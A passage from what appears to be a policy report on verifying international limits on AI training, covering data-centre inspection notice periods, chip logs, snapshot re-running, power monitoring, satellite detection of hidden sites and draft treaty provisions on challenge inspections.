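| Chips | Two days for 20 crews (assumed) | 96% in place | About half in place | How much computing the site could do |
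| Building and power supply | Months (assumed) | In place | In place | The same, more roughly |

The most revealing evidence about the suspected run disappears fastest. The equipment lasts longer, but the company has already declared it and could use it equally well for lawful work. Wiring would matter more if an agreement limited how many chips a site could connect, a possibility mentioned in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

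Cutting the notice from 24 hours to two would make it harder to forge logs, rehearse answers or remove equipment. The operator could still remove the job and the weights well within two hours, just as it could remove a document in the comparison of warning times. To catch the job in progress, inspectors would have to be inside already or arrive within minutes of the operator's first warning.

### Nothing like a uranium particle

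At Varamin, inspectors found uranium more than 16 years after Iran had demolished most of the site. A chip keeps no comparable trace of its past work. The company could train a forbidden model on a chip in the morning and use the same chip to answer customers' questions in the afternoon. The new job overwrites the chip's working memory, and the cooling system carries away the heat. The suspected run would have used up to 96 million kilowatt-hours in 40 days, but so would 40 days of inference at full power.

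Forensic examiners can sometimes recover deleted files from a storage drive, but only if the operator was careless, and a large AI company would have specialists who know how to delete data properly. Model weights also do not spread into drains or the soil outside the way uranium dust can.

The trained model is the one lasting product of the run, and the company has to keep at least one copy to benefit from it. That copy might be on a drive in another country. If the company later used the model, the effects could reveal it, for instance through scientific or military advances that could not have come from its declared models. But Baker and colleagues warn that such effects might not become visible until the model had caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage.

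Inspectors who arrive after a deletion therefore depend on records that were made while the job was running and that the operator could not alter. Wasil and colleagues conclude that data-centre inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training. With such records, inspectors can still investigate a run that ended weeks earlier, so the length of notice matters much less. Without them, inspectors would probably find the chips doing permitted work, even if they gave only two hours' notice.

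### Logs from chips and cables

The chips could keep the records themselves. Baker and colleagues describe a system based on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved software. That software would write a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model, and sign it with a key that the chip's owner cannot read. Inspectors would check the chips for physical signs of tampering.

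A signature proves that a certificate is genuine, but the company could still delete a certificate that recorded a forbidden job. The software can make deletions detectable by including in each certificate a number calculated from the previous certificate, so that a missing one breaks the chain. The inspectorate would also have to receive the latest number regularly, because a company that had obtained the signing key could otherwise rebuild the whole chain without the forbidden job.

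Programmers have released a limited version of such certificates, and several manufacturers build related security features into their chips. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these features to pilot confidential tests with OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, and the AI developer Anthropic. A government determined to cheat would be a much harder test. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology, and manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's older H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

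Network taps, separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, avoid the need to trust the chips. In large training runs, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, so the traffic should look different from that of a site that only runs models to answer questions. Analysts could compare the sample with the jobs the company had declared.

Some taps could be added to existing data centres, but they would see only part of the traffic. To record all traffic between the chips, manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary equipment that sits next to the chips or in the same package. The taps would also be of little use if the company encrypted the data and kept the key. The company would want proof that the devices were not spying on it, so Baker and colleagues suggest open designs that both sides inspect. Baker and colleagues also found that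 most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no research in early 2025.

### Repeating part of the training

Stored snapshots of the weights allow a more direct check. The company saves the state of its model at regular intervals, together with the code and data it used between snapshots. Inspectors choose an interval at random, load the snapshot from its start onto computers they trust, repeat the training and check whether the result approximately matches the snapshot from its end. The match is only approximate because large computations on AI chips do not always give exactly the same result twice.

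The idea predates the recent studies. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a technical way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, drew on that work to argue that chip-based checks might be feasible without exposing secrets or slowing the chips much, though they needed further research. Baker and colleagues cite Shavit's paper as one source for re-running random segments.

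In the hypothetical data centre, hourly snapshots over 40 days would produce 960 intervals. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need 34 hours to repeat one hour of the whole site's work, so checking five intervals would take a week. If the company had falsified a fifth of the intervals, five random checks would have a 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵) chance of including at least one, and ten would have an 89 per cent chance.

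Inspectors can make these checks long after the visit, provided the company could not have replaced the snapshots in the meantime. To remove any doubt, the company could send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of each snapshot as soon as it saved the file. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the file, and practically any change to the file produces a different number. The company would keep its weights secret until the inspectorate selected an interval.

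A company might still fake snapshots that pass the test without having done the training it claims. Researchers have developed further tests for such fakes, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting them as an open problem. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running is likely to remain useful even if training methods change, because inspectors could adapt the details.

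Re-running also has a larger gap, because it checks only the work a company has declared. A company that says it did no training will hand over no snapshots. So inspectors also need to check whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were busy.

### Chip-hours and electricity

Over 40 days, 34,000 chips provide about 33 million chip-hours. Suppose power readings show the chips were busy almost all that time, but the company's declared inference should have needed only 12 million chip-hours. About 20 million would be unexplained. The company might claim that its software was inefficient, but inspectors could run samples of it on a trusted cluster and measure how long they took.

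This resembles the material accounting that revealed a shortfall in Iran's uranium, and it has a similar weakness, because inspectors can mistake small diversions for measurement error. If inspectors could account for the chips' work only to within 10 per cent, the company could use 3,400 chips without detection. Those chips would take 170 days to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but only 17 days if the agreement set the limit at 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues expect the method to become less suitable as developers learn to build capable models with less computing.

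Electricity data have an advantage over a company's own logs because the grid operator may already hold a copy. If the site's consumption dropped sharply a minute after a notice arrived, the drop would remain in the operator's records. An innocent company might also pause some work to protect its customers' secrets, so inspectors could reasonably ask about a drop but could not treat it as proof of a violation. A guilty company could avoid the drop by switching the chips to permitted work.

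Finer measurements might reveal training itself. The chips in a training run repeatedly calculate and exchange results, which gives their power consumption a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter outside the chips. Because the frequency drifts, the detector tracks it with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely path through noisy data. The paper also estimates what a company would have to pay to defeat the detector, and considers other kinds of work whose power consumption resembles that of training.

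The paper had no measurements from real data centres. Its test data came from a mathematical model, adapted from one that other researchers had developed to study power-grid stability. The method therefore still needs a trial at a working site. It also needs a fast enough meter. If a training cycle lasted five seconds, a meter that recorded one average every 15 minutes would blend 180 cycles into a single figure and would not show the rhythm. The inspectorate would have to install a faster meter before the suspected run began and store the readings where the company could not change them.

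| Record | What it could establish | What it misses | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip logs | Which code and data produced a model | Work on chips that the owner has compromised | Limited versions exist; current security is probably too weak against a state |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared jobs | Traffic that bypasses the taps or that inspectors cannot decrypt | Needs new analysis methods and, for full coverage, new hardware |
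| Weight snapshots and re-running | Whether declared training happened as claimed | Training that the company does not declare | Researchers have tested the principle; fakes remain a problem |
| Ordinary electricity records | How much power the site used and when | What the chips were computing | In use for billing |
| Fast power readings | Whether the chips were probably training | Disguised training; the content of the model | Tested on simulated data |

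The records have different gaps, so they are more useful together. A company that kept an undeclared run out of its snapshots would still have to explain the missing chip-hours, and one that falsified its chip logs would have to make the false jobs match the power readings. Each additional deception would also involve more people. According to Baker and colleagues, states could introduce whistleblower programmes and interviews with less preparation than other methods, although the reliability of both depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

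### A data centre that nobody declared

If the company had instead built the same 100-megawatt data centre without declaring it, the inspectorate would have none of these records, but the site's size would make it hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, which leaves plenty of time for satellites to photograph the construction.

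Epoch AI looks for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. It estimates the computing equipment's power consumption from the number and size of the cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

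Such estimates are usually less precise. Epoch AI says that about 80 per cent of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the hypothetical site, that would mean between 24,000 and 48,000 chips, enough to cross the 10²⁶ limit in 12 to 24 days. Epoch AI can also misidentify equipment. It once estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

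In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. This is a poor measure of how well a government could find secret sites, because Epoch AI relies mostly on public information and concentrates on the United States. A government could also use infrared images, electricity data and reports from spies. But most of the companies in the database were not trying to hide. Wasil and colleagues point out that an operator could build underground or conceal the cooling. Baker and colleagues reply that unusual construction would probably cost more and involve more people who could reveal it.

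If the agreement required companies to declare every large data centre, the chips at an undeclared site would themselves be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the company had used them for. With the crews assumed earlier, about half the racks would still be there after 24 hours. If the inspectorate first had to ask questions about the site, the company could have weeks to empty it. Inspectors would then find a building with far more power and cooling than a warehouse needs, but nothing in it would show whether the missing chips had trained a forbidden model, served customers or run weather simulations.

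Satellite images can reveal even less about how an operating site is used. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is renting the chips in a data centre it has studied in detail. A company could also divide its work among several sites. Ten 10-megawatt sites would each hold about 3,400 chips in 47 racks, and Epoch AI says it misses many sites below 100 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that splitting a large training run would make it harder to detect, and that advances in training methods increasingly let developers do more with less computing.

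Tracking chips from the factory could help with both hidden and divided sites. Suppose a register listed the owner and location of four million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped for data centres in 2023. If 34,000 of them had gone to secret sites, they would make up 0.85 per cent of the register. Inspectors who asked to see 500 chips chosen at random would have about a 99 per cent chance of selecting at least one of those 34,000 (1 − 0.9915⁵⁰⁰). Dividing the secret chips among ten sites would not reduce that chance.

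The calculation assumes that the register is complete and that owners cannot forge a chip's identity. Chips that companies bought before the register existed would be a particular problem, though Baker and colleagues think inspectors could verify many of them retroactively. Two-hour notice would help with these checks, because an owner given a day's notice might have time to bring the selected chip back from a secret site.

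## What access rights to AI data centres would need

Since at least 2023, researchers have been working out how inspectors might check AI data centres under an international agreement. They borrow mainly from nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member state demand a challenge inspection of a place where it suspects a violation. Few of their proposals specify how many hours' notice the host would get.

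### Hours, or only "short notice"

In 2023 Baker described the Additional Protocol's 24-hour and two-hour notice periods and argued that inspectors of AI chips could adapt methods that states had already accepted at nuclear sites. Baker presented the two-hour rule as shorter notice for inspections that the older agreements allowed, but the rule's main value was that it gave inspectors access to other buildings on the site. An AI agreement that copied only the shorter notice period would give inspectors faster access to the same few rooms.

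A year later, Wasil and colleagues proposed visits to declared data centres, permanent inspectors at some of them, and challenge inspections "on short notice", but did not specify how many hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses the same phrase to describe the top level of an audit scheme by Brundage and colleagues. That level also includes destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring designed to detect deception. Brundage and colleagues consider it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", but the 2026 paper rates ordinary physical inspections as deployable now. Inspectors can already count chips, but it is much harder to catch a determined operator who lies about how the chips are used.

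The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in the earlier data-centre example. It would give a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site.

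*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) deals with American export controls but suggests that the same checks could support a future treaty. It sets no notice period for visits, though it suggests giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send in a chip that inspectors have selected.

| Proposal | Notice | Grounds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection (Wasil and colleagues) | "Short notice" | Suspected non-compliance | Left open |
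| Suspected site (Scher and colleagues) | 24 hours | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | An Executive Council, by consensus |
| Declared site (Scher and colleagues) | None, because monitoring is continuous | None needed | The treaty's technical body chooses the methods |
| Data-centre visit (Avellar and Grunewald) | Scheduled or unannounced | Risk level and compliance history | The American export-control agency; accredited auditors could carry out the visit |
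| Chip return (Avellar and Grunewald) | 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip | Random selection | The same agency or auditors |

Inspections are common in such plans, even those that don't specify a notice period. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven included on-site inspectors and six included challenge inspections. Only the draft treaty would also require states to gather their AI chips into monitored facilities, which would leave inspectors with fewer places to visit.

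### Declaring the chips and the people who rent them

Under the Additional Protocol, a state's map of a nuclear site defines where two-hour access applies. The draft treaty would use a register of chips instead. Within 120 days, each state would list every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, number and type, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead.

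That threshold is far below what satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s or more, if nobody is trying to hide them. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. To find an undeclared cluster of 20 chips, inspectors would need an informant or a sales record, and the owner could drive the chips away long before a 24-hour notice period ended.

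A cluster of only 16 H100s would take almost two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that it needs about a week for 10²². At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H100s would take about 27 hours. Larger clusters could therefore break the limit sooner, but they are also easier to see. Koopmanschap and Barten warn, however, that a state might conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

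Rented computing is harder to fit into the nuclear model. A reactor's operator works on site and is responsible for its fuel, but a data centre's owner may rent chips to a foreign customer who trains a model remotely and keeps the code, staff and finished weights abroad. Scher and colleagues mention a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Under their rules on research, each of the three states would be responsible for its part. Chips rented to customers from states outside the treaty would still be monitored.

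An inspector at the data centre might still find only the cloud company's records, such as who paid for how many chips and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to each customer, a method they rate as new and moderately effective. A useful register would therefore list the large customers as well as the chips. Inspectors would also need access to the customer's offices to question the people who ran the computing job, and those offices might be in a country that has not signed the agreement.

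### One clock for declared sites, another for suspected ones

The two-hour nuclear rule depends on inspectors already being on the site. The draft treaty suggests that teams should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. That fits a 24-hour notice period, but a two-hour period would require inspectors who live nearby. An AI agreement could at least drop the protocol's restriction of access to working hours, because data centres run day and night.

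At a suspected site, the draft's 24-hour period starts when the Executive Council calls for an inspection. Until the inspectors enter, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The Additional Protocol has no such provision, though the convoy leaving Falluja in 1991 showed the need for one.

Searches at the gate would make it risky to drive away racks of chips, but a model's weights could leave through a cable in minutes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes something like a gate search for data. A device on the data centre's external link would record the time and a digital fingerprint of all traffic, and the operator would later have to show that the declared work accounted for the traffic. The device has to be in place before the suspicious job starts, so it could help at declared sites but not at secret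 ones.

Under Avellar and Grunewald's return request, a chip's owner would send it to the inspector instead of hosting a visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles IAEA visits to American companies, would pick a serial number at random. The owner would then have to send that chip by an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip smuggled to another country would probably arrive late or not at all.

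Returning chips should be a small burden on honest owners, since technicians at one American computing centre with 1,056 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips already replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. But a returned chip shows only that the owner still had it within reach, not what it had been computing.

### Grounds, vetoes and delays

The draft treaty's "credible information" standard is vaguer than the IAEA's, which requires a question or inconsistency to justify access to an undeclared location. A state could argue for weeks about what counts as credible.

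Technical checks could supply more definite grounds, such as a chip that does not arrive after its return is requested, or one that responds too slowly to a trusted server near its registered address. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response normally means the chip is close. A slow response may have an innocent cause, such as a roundabout network route, but it gives inspectors a reason to ask.

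Inspectors would probably depend on intelligence agencies to find secret sites. Baker examined four states where the IAEA had investigated undeclared nuclear facilities and found that tips from such agencies were the main trigger in three. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would be the best-informed accusers and the most likely suspects. If accused, either could object, as Iran has, that a hostile government forged the evidence.

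The draft's voting rule would make this worse. Any member may request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, where most of the world's largest training runs take place. As written, the article on inspections makes no exception for inspections on a member's own territory, so either country could block a visit to its own data centres.

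Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. IAEA staff can request complementary access without a vote. Either rule would remove the veto, though the United States and China might then refuse to join.

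The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. After the twentieth, a government would know that its undeclared sites were safe from challenge inspections until the following year, which is the same weakness found in Dresher's inspection game.

Scher and colleagues want a much faster process than the Iran deal's 24 days. An accused state would acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. But they set no time limit for the council's decision. If the state took all five days, the council debated for three more and the inspectors then gave 24 hours' notice, the state would have nine days' warning. The 20 crews imagined earlier could empty a 100-megawatt data centre in about two days. A member can avoid the five-day wait by asking for an inspection at once, so the council's lack of a deadline is the more serious gap.

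### Who goes in, and what they may see

The draft treaty would have its technical body keep lists of acceptable inspectors, whereas the Additional Protocol relies on multiple-entry visas. The lists are needed because the accused state and the accuser must both approve the team. Agreeing on names early prevents disputes when inspectors arrive, but it also lets a government exclude the best specialists, as Iran did with experienced IAEA inspectors in 2023.

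Baker and colleagues compare inspectors from a rival state with inspectors from a third party. Hosts may trust third-party inspectors more to keep secrets safe, but a third-party team would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence that a major power gathers. One compromise is a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

Inspectors also need to confirm who they are meeting and check more than the labels on servers. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. Reading the stickers alone would not have exposed the replicas. One defendant allegedly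 posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the machines work and checking the identity of the company's representatives against a list sent in advance. A stronger test would verify a running chip's identity with its built-in cryptographic key. A company that has to send names, an inventory and a map of the racks before each inspection knows that one is coming, so for unannounced visits it would have to keep these documents on file and up to date all year.

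Once inside, inspectors would need a form of managed access. Covering sensitive equipment would not be enough, because the file that inspectors need as evidence may be the one the operator needs to keep secret. Inspectors can use serial numbers to check where chips are, but to check what the chips trained, someone may have to analyse the model, its code and its data.

The draft treaty bars inspectors of approved training runs from removing data or storage devices. It also allows sensitive sites to rely more on automated checks and give foreigners less physical access. Baker and colleagues suggest using computers that both sides have secured to analyse the files and tell the inspectorate only whether the operator complied. Human auditors who needed to see more might volunteer to work in physical isolation. AI auditors could eventually do this work, and the inspectorate could wipe their memory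 afterwards.

Inspecting a cloud company's data centre also involves its customers, a difficulty that does not arise with reactors. A hospital that rents chips, for example, must protect its patients' records and never agreed to an inspection. The simplest remedy would be a clause permitting inspections in every large rental contract, much as one country in Rockwood's survey made IAEA access a condition of its permits.

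### What happens after a refusal

The IAEA's Board can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, but it took more than five years to make that finding after Iran refused access in January 2020. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat refusing access as a breach in itself and presume that the refusal hides a more serious violation.

Under the draft treaty, the council could order extra monitoring, make a state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres. Penalties this drastic may be hard to use against a state that has only refused inspectors entry. Critics raised the same objection to the Iran deal.

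Another provision in the draft seems more practical. If inspectors cannot verify how chips are being used, the operator must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. The IAEA has no comparable power over a reactor. The penalty takes effect without proof of guilt, costs the operator money every hour and ends when access resumes. It cannot help at a secret site, though, because inspectors cannot tell whether the operator has obeyed.

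*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using trade instead. Only states that an international agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This would give importers a strong reason to cooperate, but countries that make their own chips or already have enough would have much less reason to do so. A country that lost its imports could also rent computing abroad, unless the ban covered remote use.

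### Short visits or permanent presence

Continuous monitoring makes sense at large declared sites because a violation there could take only hours. The 100-megawatt data centre described earlier would pass the draft treaty's limit in about four hours, so a run could start and finish between a 24-hour notice and the inspectors' arrival. The same data centre would take 17 days to pass the higher limit in the earlier example, and frequent surprise visits would have a reasonable chance of catching that run.

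The draft therefore calls for continuous verification at every declared cluster, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. Other industries also have permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator keeps two at each commercial power plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often make up for monitoring technology that is not ready.

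But permanent presence needs far more people. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, including many that are not used for AI. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, so covering every site would take roughly 1,700 to 6,600 people. The IAEA's complementary access visits in 2019 averaged 1.9 days of inspectors' time. At that rate, about 25 full-time inspectors could visit all 1,325 sites twice a year. An agreement could reserve permanent inspectors for the few sites where the limit could be broken within days and rely on surprise visits elsewhere.

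Two AI companies have already given outsiders lasting access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees', and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

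These evaluators may learn more from daily contact with a company than a visitor could in an afternoon, but their access depends on agreements with the companies. No treaty gives them a right to enter a building the company has not offered to show, and no government has promised to act if a company turns them away.

### Espionage, cost and sovereignty

Secrecy is the most serious objection to inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their treaty could leak sensitive information. Baker replies that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. This answers the worry about revealing a data centre's location, but it is less convincing about the contents, because a spy with access to the right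 computer could copy a model, while seeing a missile is not enough to copy it. Baker accepts that inspectors would first need secure methods that protect privacy.

Baker calculated that inspections of large data centres would cost no more, or not much more, than the nuclear inspections that states already accept. The cost depends heavily on the size above which data centres are inspected. The upper estimate of 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts is close to the number of facilities and other locations where the IAEA worked in 2024. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, or about 8 to 23 times as many. Avellar and Grunewald already consider the American export-control agency short of resources, even if Congress grants the $450 million requested for 2027. They would reserve visits for high-risk exports and let accredited private auditors do some of the work.

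Governments may also resent foreign inspectors on principle, and private owners could resist too. In the United States, owners might insist on a warrant, as they can with the IAEA. Wasil and colleagues expect that a state's willingness to accept inspectors will depend on how much it distrusts other states and how dangerous it believes AI to be.

Baker advises starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly, because the strongest nuclear inspection regimes all grew out of weaker ones. That history gives some hope that states will eventually accept strong AI inspections. But nuclear inspections became much stronger only after Iraq had come close to a bomb, and governments might not get a similar warning about AI in time.

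### What governments had agreed by December 2026

None of the main commitments governments had announced by early December 2026 is known to include a right to inspect data centres at short notice.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (December 2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump in September. A company that hires its own auditor can usually agree on the date of the visit with the auditor.

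A separate executive order from June called for a voluntary framework that would give the American government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). This access to finished models would not reveal a secret training run. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

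Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines.

American export controls come closest to a working inspection system. Avellar and Grunewald describe on-site inspections as an established way to check exported chips. Some approved foreign data centres must also keep inventory logs and report twice a year. In March 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. These measures are all meant to show where American chips have gone, and they give other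 countries no right to inspect data centres in the United States.
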